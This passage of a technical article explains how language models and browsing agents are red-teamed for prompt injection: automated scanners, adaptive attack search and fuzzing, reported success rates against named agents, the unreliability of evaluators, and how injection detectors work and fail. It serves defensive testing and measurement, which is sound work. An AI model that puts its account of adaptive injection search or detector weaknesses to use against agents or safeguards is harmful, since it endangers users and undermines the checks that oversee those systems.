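The objection is therefore sound when someone presents a path as proof of a vulnerability. But the skills were identical for all six models, and whether an attack worked depended only on the model. A company that switches to a cheaper model could make a harmless path exploitable without changing its own code. A tester has to attack a particular model to learn how often it follows injected instructions.

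## Testing a model by attacking it

The most direct way to learn how often a model breaks a policy is to attack it and count the failures. Security teams call this red teaming. Microsoft's red team once worked entirely by hand and now uses automation to help, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). Automation lets the team try many more attacks and repeat each one often enough to estimate how likely a failure is.

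### The parts of a scanner

Two free tools, garak from the chip company NVIDIA and PyRIT from Microsoft, show how this automation works. Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues (2024) modelled garak on Nmap, a program that maps a computer network by sending packets and analysing the replies. Garak sends attack prompts instead of packets. Garak and PyRIT have much the same parts under different names.

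| Part | What it does | Name in garak | Name in PyRIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock of attack prompts | Supplies the inputs meant to provoke a failure | Probes | Datasets |
| Rewriter | Changes a prompt before it goes out | Buffs | Converters |
| Connection | Passes prompts to the target and collects replies | Generators | Targets |
| Evaluator | Decides whether an attack succeeded | Detectors | Scorers |
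| Coordinator | Runs the other parts together | Harnesses | Attacks |
| Record | Keeps prompts, replies and verdicts | Reports and hit logs | Memory |

The scanner garak can test a bare model or a complete application with tools and safeguards. According to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, it has more than 190 probes, each aimed at one kind of failure, such as a jailbreak, a prompt injection or the leakage of training data. By default, garak collects five replies to each attack prompt, but an attack that works one time in twenty has a 77% chance of failing all five times.

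Each garak probe comes with recommended evaluators. The simplest search the reply for a telltale phrase. Another checks a public index to see whether a software package the model recommended exists. For failures without such signs, like toxic language, garak uses trained classifiers. Any evaluator errors carry over into the scanner's results.

At the end of a run, the tester has a log of every prompt, reply and verdict, a shorter log of the successful attacks, and a summary that lists the highest failure rates first. Garak can group the results by OWASP's risk list or by another scheme. Derczynski and colleagues warn that different groupings give the same run different top-level scores, so two such scores are comparable only if they use the same grouping.

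Microsoft's *PyRIT* can also test a complete application, for instance by operating it through a web browser. A single attack can use several targets, which is useful for testing indirect prompt injection. PyRIT can first save a document containing the test instruction to a storage account, then have the assistant under test read it. In the architecture Microsoft describes, the attack can also use the evaluator's verdict to choose the next prompt.

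### Replay, variation and search

Replaying a fixed list of attack prompts shows whether a target fails on known attacks. Because the list stays the same, a developer can compare two models or check that an update has not brought back an old weakness. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) replayed 5,968 of garak's attack prompts against a pattern-matching detector designed without them. The detector flagged 55.2% of the prompts.

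Published lists of attacks lose value quickly. Derczynski and colleagues point out that developers can work to score well on known attacks without caring whether the improvement carries over to new ones. They also concede that a test with a fixed plan is brittle and covers little of what a user could type.

A scanner can extend its list of prompts by adding variants that paraphrase, translate or encode the text. PyRIT can also place the text on an image. Variants can reveal that a model has learned to refuse a particular wording rather than the underlying request. They can also expose weaknesses that come with greater ability. In an example on garak's page, ChatGPT was much more susceptible to encoded instructions than an older GPT-3 model, presumably because it was better at decoding them. But if the scanner ignores the model's replies when it makes variants, most of the variants may fail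 for the same reason.

In a guided search, the target's replies determine what to try next. Garak includes an attacking model that converses with the target and adapts to its answers. Garak's developers trained this model on conversations in which other models had failed. This kind of search can find attacks that are not on any list, including some that work only on the system being tested.

### Fuzzing without branches

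Guided search closely resembles fuzzing. *PROMPTFUZZ* (2024) applies fuzzing to prompt injection. The tester starts with a pool of inputs called seeds. The fuzzer picks a seed, alters it, sends it to the target, evaluates the response, and adds the altered input to the pool if it is promising.

AFL, a fuzzer for ordinary programs, uses code coverage to pick its seeds. It keeps an input that reaches a new branch even if nothing crashes, because further changes to that input may cause a crash. A search for attacks on a language model needs another measure of progress.

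In *AgentVigil*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) count tasks instead of code branches. Their fuzzer tries each injection on a set of tasks and learns only whether each attack succeeded. They feared that such sparse feedback would make the search random, so they score an injection by its success rate plus a bonus for breaking tasks that had resisted all earlier ones. If one injection breaks three tasks that others had already broken, and a second breaks only one task but is the first to do so, the second has the lower success rate but earns the bonus, so the fuzzer is more likely to build on it. The fuzzer also favours injections it has rarely used as starting points. AgentVigil reached success rates of 71% against an agent using o3-mini and 70% against one using GPT-4o, on two different benchmarks. Both rates are nearly double those of the benchmarks' own attacks.

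A tester who can see inside the model can measure coverage there. Neuron coverage treats each neuron, one of the network's small computing units, as if it were a branch:

`coverage = neurons that exceed a set activation on at least one test input ÷ all neurons`

Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested neuron coverage and several refinements of it on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?*. The measures tracked the variety of a test set fairly well, in 26 of 33 set-ups by one test and 30 by another. But inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy inputs did, and using coverage to guide test generation produced less than 5% more adversarial inputs. High neuron coverage therefore suggests that a test set is varied, but it is very weak evidence that the set would expose an attack. The models tested included small, old ones such as BERT and GPT-2, and measuring coverage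 takes more computation as models grow.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, argue that most neurons have nothing to do with safety and only add noise. They run a small set of harmful prompts through the model and record its hidden states, the numbers it computes internally for each prompt. They then find the directions in which these numbers vary most and treat each direction as a safety concept. For a new prompt *x*, the activation of concept *j* is:

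`fⱼ(x) = vⱼ · (h(x) − μ₀)`

Here *h*(*x*) is the prompt's hidden state, *μ*₀ is the average hidden state of the harmful prompts, and *v*ⱼ is the direction for concept *j*. Coverage rises when a test set activates more concepts or new combinations of them. In tests on several models, good jailbreak prompts raised the score, while harmless prompts and rewordings of the same request did not. The original set of harmful prompts limits what the measure can register. If that set contains nothing about fraud, for example, a test set could score well without testing for fraud.

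### The BrowseSafe-Adapt loop

BrowseSafe-Adapt tests agents that browse the web by running a guided search for attacks. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built it on a benchmark of web pages with injections, most of them found on real sites. Each test case combines one of these pages with a user's task, an attacker's goal and a target agent.

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own files, messages and made-up private data. Before every attempt, the system resets the sandbox to the same starting state so that one attempt can't affect the next. It then places the injection on the page, using the original wording on the first attempt, and runs the agent on the user's task.

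Next, a verifier checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal. Chen and colleagues define success before the first attempt. The verifier then checks the agent's final answer, the state of the sandbox, or both. Checking only whether the agent completed the user's task would miss most attacks. In one set of 194 successful attacks that changed something in the sandbox, the agent also completed the user's task in 182.

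If the attack fails, the verifier identifies which parts of the goal the agent did not carry out. One language model reviews the run and suggests why it failed, and another revises the wording, format or position of the injection. The user's task and the rest of the page stay the same. The cycle ends when an attack succeeds or after 64 attempts.

Repeatedly revising the latest failure tends to produce near-copies. The system therefore keeps an archive of past attempts, grouped by attack strategy and by the part of the goal they failed to reach. It chooses a group according to how far the group's best attempt got, with a bonus for groups it has seldom tried. Partial progress towards the goal thus guides the search in place of newly reached branches, and the groups keep the search varied. Occasionally, the system sets recent attempts aside and starts again from the original injection and the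 best attempts so far. *MUZZLE* (2026) describes a related system that also searches for places to put an injection and for attack paths that cross several pages and applications.

Chen and colleagues tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each. In the table, an answer goal concerns what the agent tells the user, while an action goal requires a change in the sandbox, such as a sent message.

| Model used by the agent | Original injection, one try (%) | After adaptation (%) | Answer goals, adapted (%) | Action goals, adapted (%) |
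|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1 | 30.7 | 40.6 | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5 | 65.2 | 81.4 | 28.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6 | 78.8 | 86.0 | 59.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9 | 92.9 | 96.9 | 83.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0 | 93.6 | 98.0 | 82.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 90.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6 | 95.4 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

When replayed, the original injections worked on at most 4% of tasks. Adapted attacks worked on 78.79% of tasks on average across the seven agents, and on 95.41% for the weakest. Replay was also a poor way to rank the agents. Kimi K2 looked like one of the safest under replay but was the easiest to break with adapted attacks. Sonnet 5 was the hardest to break with them, even though its replay rate was higher than Kimi K2's.

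Some of the increase comes from trying more often, because the adapted figures count a task as broken if any of up to 64 attempts worked. The effect of repetition alone can be roughly calculated. If the original injection works on an average share *p* of tasks per try, and the tries are independent, then 64 unchanged tries can break at most 1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴ of the tasks. If the measured rates are exact, that limit is about 32% for Kimi K2 and 27% for GPT-5.5, far below the 95.41% and 65.23% that the search reached. Revising the injection must account for the rest. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite the limit is 93%, so this calculation cannot separate the effect of revision from that of repetition.

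### What a clean result is worth

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90%. Attacks in another study, cited by Munirathinam, got past eight defences against indirect injection more than half the time. Many of these defences had looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks.

Passing a replay test is therefore weak evidence that a system can withstand a determined attacker. It shows that the system resists certain strings, but an attacker can revise the ones that fail. It is better evidence about attackers who don't adapt. Most of the injections that Chen and colleagues started from came from real websites, and their low success rates suggest that pasting the same text everywhere works poorly against these agents.

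A successful search, by contrast, proves that a weakness exists, as long as the evaluator judged the attack correctly and the tested system matches the deployed one. The developer can rerun the logged attack after a repair. The search does not establish how likely an outsider is to find the same attack.

A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the result depends on how hard the tester tried. Chen and colleagues repeated the Flash-Lite test with a detector screening each page before the agent read it. The search found a successful attack on 60.35% of tasks within eight attempts, 69.63% within 16 and 84.18% within 64, so a tester who stopped at eight would have reported a much safer system than one who continued to 64.

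People also find attacks that automated searches miss. Nasr and colleagues tested a selection of defences using both automated search and a competition with more than 500 human participants. Automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them. Few companies could arrange a competition of that size. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing can never prove a defence robust, and can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

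### Cost, access and feedback

Guided search needs the most attempts on the safest systems, because it uses every allowed attempt when it fails. It failed on 710 of the 1,024 tasks with Sonnet 5, and at 64 attempts each, those tasks alone required more than 45,000 runs of the agent. Each revision also needed calls to other models. Some methods need even more computation. Nasr and colleagues mention one that takes 500 steps of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens. Few developers could do this after every change to their code. Replay takes little enough computation to run each time, so guided search can be kept for larger changes, such as a new model, tool or defence.

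Nasr and colleagues argue that testers should assume an attacker with plenty of computing power. They do not consider a defence secure in the way that good encryption is if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. That is the right standard for a claim that a defence works against any attacker. A company may also reasonably ask how much more effort a defence forces an attacker to make. In the Flash-Lite test, the detector raised the average number of attempts per task from 9.73 to 16.98, which would slow an attacker down without stopping many attacks.

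Some testers can read a model's weights and internal states, while others see only the probabilities of its output tokens or the finished text. A company that rents a model through an online service usually cannot measure neuron or concept coverage, since both require internal states. This is a limited handicap, because Nasr and colleagues found attacks based on the model's internal gradients unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text. BrowseSafe-Adapt also works without the weights, but it must be able to run the agent repeatedly in a sandbox.

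The sandbox gives the simulated attacker an advantage over many real ones. BrowseSafe-Adapt receives feedback on which parts of the goal the agent failed to complete, and its reviewing model can examine the agent's answers and tool calls. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page normally sees none of this and may learn only whether the stolen data arrived. AgentVigil is closer to that situation because its search receives only whether an attack succeeded. In other ways, BrowseSafe-Adapt is more restricted than a real attacker, who might control the whole page and make more than 64 attempts.

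How much the extra feedback distorts the result depends on who can use the agent. Anyone can open an account with a public browsing agent, set it a task on a page they control, and watch what it does. An outsider can't do this with a company's internal assistant, but can practise on a similar system. Wang and colleagues tried the attacks AgentVigil found on tasks that its search had not used, and the attacks succeeded 65% of the time with o3-mini and 59% with GPT-4o. The attacks also worked 67% of the time on a Gemini model that the search had never queried.

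## What a test result does and does not show

An attack success rate depends on the evaluator as well as the model. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it as a function of both:

`ASR(E) = (1/N) × Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))`

Here *x*ᵢ is one of *N* attack prompts, *M*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's reply, and *E* is the evaluator, which returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. Replacing *E* can change the attack success rate even if the replies stay the same. If a company's rate falls from 30% to 10% after an update, the model may be safer, or the evaluator may just be counting fewer replies as successful attacks.

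### Keyword rules, model-based evaluators and exact checks

The evaluators that take the least compute look for fixed phrases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak studies counted an attack as successful if the reply did not begin with a known refusal. This rule always gives the same result for the same reply, but a reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still contain nothing harmful, or open with a refusal and then provide the forbidden material.

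A language model can judge what a reply means. Mu compared six evaluators on two sets of human-labelled replies, running five of them on the same model so that only their methods differed. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the reply answers each. On the first set, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as successful. StrongREJECT, which checks for a refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the reply is, agreed with them 89.5% of the time. Evaluators that relied mainly on a single overall verdict did worse.

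Accuracy can hide how much worse the evaluators did. Only 73 of the 330 attacks in Mu's second set succeeded, so an evaluator that always answered "failed" would have been right 78% of the time. JailbreakBench's evaluator was right 85.5% of the time on this set, but more than a third of the attacks it reported as successful had failed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found evaluators much less reliable. On 6,642 human-labelled replies, the four it tested did little better than chance. One was the HarmBench classifier, which had agreed with 88.3% of the labels in Mu's first set but was right only 45% of the time on one model's replies to plain harmful requests. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected replies. They labelled only those that another evaluator had already flagged as harmful, which left out most plain refusals and kept the harmless replies most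 likely to fool an evaluator. The result is therefore more relevant to the attacks a scan reports as successful, which developers act on, than to a whole scan, in which most replies may be refusals.

An exact check looks for a specific string or event, without judging what a reply means. Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, planted a secret key in the system prompt and searched the replies for it. An agent test can likewise look for a changed file or a sent message. These checks rarely raise false alarms and are the best choice where they fit, but they work only for harms that a tester can define as a specific event. They cannot show, for example, that a chatbot gave dangerous advice.

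### Changing the evaluators in garak

Erez and colleagues measured how much the choice of evaluator affects results in garak 0.13.2, where 82% of the built-in evaluators use fixed rules. They ran 25 attack categories against Mistral Small, Cohere's Command A and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. With up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model, they collected about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. Garak's default evaluators judged these pairs, and so did Grok 4.1, a language model given a general description of a successful attack.

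Erez and colleagues counted a category as unreliable if the two disagreed on more than 5% of its replies. By that threshold, 22 of the 25 categories were unreliable. In six categories the two disagreed on most replies, and in one of these, called Misleading, they disagreed on 97%.

Disagreement alone doesn't show which evaluator is right. Erez and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-5.2, judge the replies in those 22 categories without seeing the earlier verdicts. They treated its answers as correct, and by that measure, replacing the default evaluators with Grok raised accuracy from 72% to 89%. The table shows the overall result and selected categories.

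| Attack category | Default evaluator agreed with GPT-5.2 (%) | Grok 4.1 agreed with GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 2.0 | 93.7 |
| MalwareGen | 20.7 | 95.3 |
| Prompt Inject | 79.7 | 91.0 |
| Latent Injection | 89.3 | 91.3 |
| Package Hallucination | 90.3 | 96.3 |
| Leak Replay | 88.0 | 79.0 |
| Topic | 51.2 | 59.5 |
| All 22 categories | 72.4 | 89.3 |

The improvement is therefore an increase in agreement with another language model, GPT-5.2, which can also be wrong. The first author checked GPT-5.2 by labelling 200 replies by hand and agreed with it on 93% of them. In 10 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had recorded a success that the author rejected. This is useful evidence that the verifier works, but it rests on one person's labels and an average of eight replies per category.

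GPT-5.2's verdicts are a particularly doubtful reference for Package Hallucination, because garak looks up the recommended software packages in an index, while GPT-5.2 was given only the attack's goal, the prompt and the reply. When the two disagreed, the comparison counted garak's verdict as an error, even though it may have been correct.

Default rules beat Grok in four categories, including Leak Replay, so replacing every evaluator is not the best policy. Agreement peaked at 89.9% with 17 of the 22 evaluators replaced. But Erez and colleagues used the same results to choose the order of replacement, so the small advantage over replacing them all may not hold elsewhere. A majority vote among three models reached 88.1%, slightly below Grok alone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also found that evaluators could agree almost unanimously and still be wrong.

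Erez and colleagues report that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points depending on the evaluator. They calculated this margin for each category as the share of replies on which two evaluators, Grok and GPT-5.2, disagreed. The rate would shift by the full margin only if every disagreement went the same way. If Grok judged 20 attacks successful that GPT-5.2 did not, and GPT-5.2 judged 20 others successful that Grok did not, their success rates would be identical. The 33 points are therefore the most the rate could shift between these two evaluators, and the actual shift may be much smaller.

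Garak's developers now measure its evaluators' errors. Their *Detector Quality Metrics* describes a results file that lists each evaluator's precision and recall, and the example file covers 38 evaluators.

### Correcting a measured rate

Once a tester knows an evaluator's recall and false-positive rate, the measured success rate can be corrected. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the expected relationship:

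`observed rate = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)`

Solving for the true rate gives:

`true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)`

Suppose an evaluator has 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate, and flags 12% of attacks as successful. The true rate is then about (0.12 − 0.10) ÷ (0.80 − 0.10), or 2.9%. Out of 1,000 attacks, about 29 succeeded. The evaluator caught 23 of them and wrongly flagged 97 of the 971 failures, so about four in five of its reported successes were false.

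This correction dates from 1978 and also applies to medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to model-based evaluators in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They estimate the evaluator's recall and false-positive rate from a calibration set, which contains replies that both people and the evaluator have judged. Their formula also gives a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance variation in both the test and the calibration set.

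That range can be wide. If the example used 1,000 test replies and a calibration set of 100 successful and 100 failed attacks, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from 0 to about 10%. With 1,000 failed attacks instead of 100, the upper end would fall to about 7%. Labelling more failed attacks helps because most of the uncertainty comes from the false-positive rate.

The correction also becomes unstable when recall is close to the false-positive rate, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026). If recall is 50% and the false-positive rate is 45%, changing the observed rate by one percentage point moves the estimate by 20 percentage points.

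An evaluator's error rates on one set of replies may not hold for another. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of its evaluator on 859 human-labelled replies. The evaluator missed 16.4% of the policy violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe replies. In the benchmark itself, it flagged only 18.65% of replies to jailbreaks. With a false-positive rate of 37.9%, it should have flagged about that share even if every reply had been safe. Correcting the 18.65% for both error rates would give an impossible jailbreak success rate of minus 42%.

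The benchmark may have contained more outright refusals, which are easy to judge. The evaluator needs a calibration set that resembles the replies in the actual test. The human labels are also limited, because only one person labelled most of them. When nine reviewers labelled the same 40 replies, they agreed closely on whether each was a violation, but much less on whether it endorsed the harm or provided practical help.

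### Comparing success rates

Using the same evaluator for two models does not guarantee a fair comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against both models, and the evaluator is 80% accurate on each. But it makes different kinds of errors on the two models' replies, so the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case, a study in which evaluators often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful but seldom made this error with other models. Testers therefore need to measure the evaluator's errors separately for each model.

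Success rates for two attacks are also comparable only if both attacks had the same number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. The first method generated 392 replies to each request and counted as successful if the best-scoring reply succeeded, while the second was judged on a single reply. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

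Simply repeating a request can look as effective as a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 a set of plain requests 50 times each, with a setting that made its replies very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Another study reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods against the same model, although it used a different evaluator.

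Repeating a test also gives the evaluator more chances to make a mistake. An evaluator that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies as successful attacks has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that can try thousands of small variations on a request. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after correction for false positives. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies to a request before counting the attack as successful.

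A test may count an answer as a successful attack even though the answer breaks no policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten test requests about political activities that another study had classed as harmful. Answering would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed.

### When every attack fails

A scan with no successful attacks does not rule out a small success rate. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when *p* is about 1%, so 300 failures put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives limits of 0.57% for 520 attempts and 0.14% for 2,100.

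The same paper considers a model that produces harmful output on one prompt in a thousand. Such a model has a 73.1% chance of passing a 313-prompt test without a failure. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 3,000 prompts.

These limits assume that the evaluator notices every success. If no successes are reported in 300 attempts, the limit is about 1.2% when the evaluator's recall is 80% and about 5% when its recall is 20%. If its recall is unknown, a reported rate of 0% sets no limit, because the evaluator may be unable to recognise a success. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of evaluators for agents that handle transactions, therefore concludes that a tester needs independent human labels to interpret a zero.

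The attempts must also be independent and come from the same source as the attacks the tester wants to draw conclusions about. Thirty rewordings of each of ten attacks make 300 prompts, but they may all fail for the same ten reasons, in which case they provide much less evidence than 300 unrelated attacks would.

The sampling assumption fails when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 always works. A random test of 300 prompts has a 99.7% chance of missing it, and the conclusion that fewer than 1% of prompts from the tested source work is correct. But an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time. The attacker's success rate can therefore be far higher than the measured rate, as it was in the previous section's browsing tests when guided search replaced fixed injections.

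### Why repeated tests give different results

Random sampling can change a test result even if the model and the prompt stay the same. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared single replies from Llama 3.1 8B with the majority verdict on 20 replies to the same prompt. A single reply matched the majority 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three replies matched it 95% of the time. The paper recommends at least three replies per prompt. Three replies may be enough to learn what a model usually does, but they are too few for a security test. If four of 20 replies are harmful, the majority verdict is "safe", but an attacker can still get a harmful reply by repeating the prompt.

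Erez and colleagues switched off random sampling but still repeated every scan, because commercial model services can return slightly different answers to identical requests.

A provider can also update a model without changing the name customers use. Evertz and colleagues ran their secret-key test on two dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 1,000 attempts across 16 types of attack. The attacks succeeded in 4.63% of attempts on one version and 16.11% on the other, so a report that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" would not show which result applied.

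A test result for one copy of a downloaded model may not apply to another, because distributors often offer compressed copies. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but can change the model's behaviour. Evertz and colleagues tested two distributors' 4-bit copies of CodeLlama 7B and measured success rates of 15.49% and 58.16%. A developer who tests one copy and deploys the other could greatly underestimate the risk.

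Maple and colleagues sometimes could not reproduce published success rates when preparing their benchmark. They point to differing definitions and evaluators, and to newer models that resist old attacks better. They also lost two of the ten models they had chosen when a hosting company changed its service.

### Common faults in published research

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security, published at eight leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers acknowledged only 15.7% of these problems. The most common pitfall was failing to identify the tested model precisely. It affected 53 papers throughout and nine in part, and none of them discussed it. In 34 papers, the researchers drew conclusions about models they had not tested, often larger ones.

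Test data can also leak into training data, which makes a system look better than it is. Evertz and colleagues trained models to find software vulnerabilities and added 20% of the test examples to the training set. This raised the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. A prompt-injection detector's score could be inflated in the same way if its developers trained and tested it on overlapping collections of public attacks. The review may overstate how common leakage is, because 27 of the 47 papers it counted were only "likely" cases. Evertz and colleagues also found no signs of leakage from one popular dataset when they checked seven existing models.

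Some systems never see the evidence they are supposed to detect. About half of the vulnerable functions in three common datasets were longer than 512 tokens, the most that some models in the reviewed papers could read at once. The rest of the pitfalls are:

- using labels from a language model without checking them
- giving every model the same prompt, even if it suits some better than others
- training on web data that an attacker may have poisoned
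- training on text that other models generated
- mistaking an irrelevant pattern in the data for the weakness itself

Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model version, access date, quantisation level, sampling settings and prompt format. If a language model judged the results, people should check a large enough sample of its verdicts. But publishing everything can make a test less useful, because developers can then train their models to pass it. For this reason, Maple and colleagues let only authorised reviewers inspect their attack prompts and the details of their evaluator.

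## Recognising injected instructions in text

A detector for injected instructions usually sits between an agent and its tools and screens each web page, email or database record before the agent reads it. It should flag content meant to redirect the agent from the user's task and pass everything else. If it flags something, the application can remove the text, stop the task or ask a person.

Harmless text often contains instructions, such as "click this button" on a web page or "send the file by Friday" in an email. *AlignSentinel* (2026) argues that most earlier detectors treat any text containing an instruction as malicious. It instead uses three classes: instructions that conflict with the model's higher-priority instructions, instructions that agree with them, and content with no relevant instructions. The same sentence can fall into different classes depending on the task. A line asking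 the reader to forward an invoice to accounts is legitimate if the user told the assistant to deal with invoices, but it redirects the assistant if the user only wanted a summary. Most detectors receive the text without the user's request, so they have to rely on the text's wording.

### Pattern rules and trained classifiers

The simplest detector is a list of suspicious phrases and text patterns. Shire and Kim (2026) wrote one for *PIDS-Bench* that looks for attempts to override instructions, extract the system prompt, assign the model a role or hide text in an encoding. On an ordinary test set, it raised no false alarms but caught only 3.5% of attacks. It also flagged 22.9% of 1,472 harmless prompts chosen because they resemble attacks, many of which only discuss security.

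Munirathinam, who develops the rule-based detector tested earlier on garak's prompts, reports much higher recall. Across three benchmarks, the rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly tell a model to ignore its instructions, but only 35–45% of subtler indirect injections. On another public dataset, the same rules had an F1 score of just 0.033. Recall depends heavily on whether the test attacks use phrases the developer expected.

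Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of harmless and injected text, then give each new text a score. Most are small language models adapted for this task. They can recognise attacks that are worded in new ways, but they can also learn to treat words common in attacks as a sign of attack. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports results on harmless prompts containing one, two or three of these trigger words. One classifier, Granite, wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The paper's own classifier flagged none of the prompts.

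Shire and Kim's best classifier had an F1 score of 0.988 on held-out data, yet flagged 31% of harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Raising the threshold helped little, because the classifier gave many of these prompts scores close to 1. No threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while reducing false positives on these prompts to 10%. When the researchers also trained the classifier on harmless examples they had written, false positives nearly disappeared on similar examples but fell much less on the public prompts. Shire and Kim deliberately chose difficult prompts, so the 31% rate is not an estimate for ordinary traffic, but is more relevant to a security company's help desk.

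### The same detectors inside an agent

Agents mostly read database records, lists and short confirmations, which look quite different from the prompts in these tests. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran 15 detectors on the text that tools return to agents. Liu produced harmless examples by executing the correct tool calls for each task in two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without a language model. Liu then repeated the calls with injections planted in the data, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean one.

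The table shows six of the detectors. "Clean outputs flagged" uses each detector's normal threshold, while recall uses a threshold that gives 1% false positives. BIPIA is an older benchmark with injections in emails, tables and answers to coding questions.

| Detector | Clean outputs flagged, AgentDojo / τ-bench (%) | AgentDojo tasks blocked (%) | Recall, AgentDojo (%) | Recall, τ-bench (%) | Recall, BIPIA (%) |
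|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5 / 11.0 | 59.8 | 2.1 | 52.7 | 95.1 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1 / 66.9 | 69.1 | 0.5 | 10.1 | 0.7 |
| Prismor | 6.5 / 46.2 | 17.5 | 72.2 | 15.2 | 4.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2 (Meta, larger version) | 0.6 / 0.0 | 2.1 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 10.4 |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9 / 0.0 | 3.1 | 73.8 | 90.8 | 3.5 |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0 / 0.7 | 0.0 | 82.2 | 100.0 | 37.7 |

PIGuard gave its maximum score to a message confirming that a password had been updated. It flagged 29.5% of clean outputs, which would have blocked 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks because one false alarm can stop a task. It did very well on BIPIA because its training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. None of the attack strings in Liu's BIPIA test appear in that data, but they came from the same generator and were placed in the same kinds of document.

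Having seen an attack's wording in training did not help PIGuard when the surrounding text was new. Its training data contained 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of outputs carrying those attacks and 55.8% of outputs carrying the nine it had not seen. Horizon-Labs scored highest on both agent benchmarks. Its training data had no detected overlap with either benchmark, but it did include injections in documents and tool outputs. A company choosing a detector should therefore test it on its own agent's traffic. False-positive rates are easier to measure than detection rates because measuring them requires no attacks, and in Liu's tests they were fairly consistent between the two agent benchmarks.

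### Asking a general model to judge

A general-purpose model can also act as the detector. The developer gives it the text and asks whether the text contains an injection. This needs no training examples, and the developer can include the user's request. Liu tested two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using only one wording of the question. At a 1% false positive rate, the models caught 54–78% of injections on the two agent benchmarks, fewer than the best trained detectors did.

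Giving a detector the user's request can make it less accurate if it hasn't learned to use the request. When Liu gave the request to Sheltron, a small trained classifier, the share of clean τ-bench outputs it flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. A general model is better suited to comparing a request with a document, but like the models that scan skills, it is itself vulnerable to injection.

### Known-answer detection

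Known-answer detection uses a model's weakness for injected instructions as the test. The detector gives a separate model a small control task, such as repeating a random secret string while ignoring the text that follows, and then appends the suspicious content. If the model repeats the string, the detector passes the content. If it doesn't, something in the content probably distracted it. The rule is:

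`flag x if k does not appear in g(s, x)`

Here *x* is the content, *k* is the secret string, *s* is the control instruction and *g* is the model that does the task. The defender chooses *k* at random, so an attacker can't simply include it in the content.

An ordinary model sometimes repeats the string despite an injection, or fails to repeat it when the content is clean. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains *g* to be more easily disrupted by injections. The training alternates between two steps. The first searches for injected text that would hijack the application's model but still let *g* repeat the string. The second adjusts *g* so that this text stops it from repeating the string, while clean text still doesn't. Making *g* more vulnerable does little harm because the application uses it only for this check.

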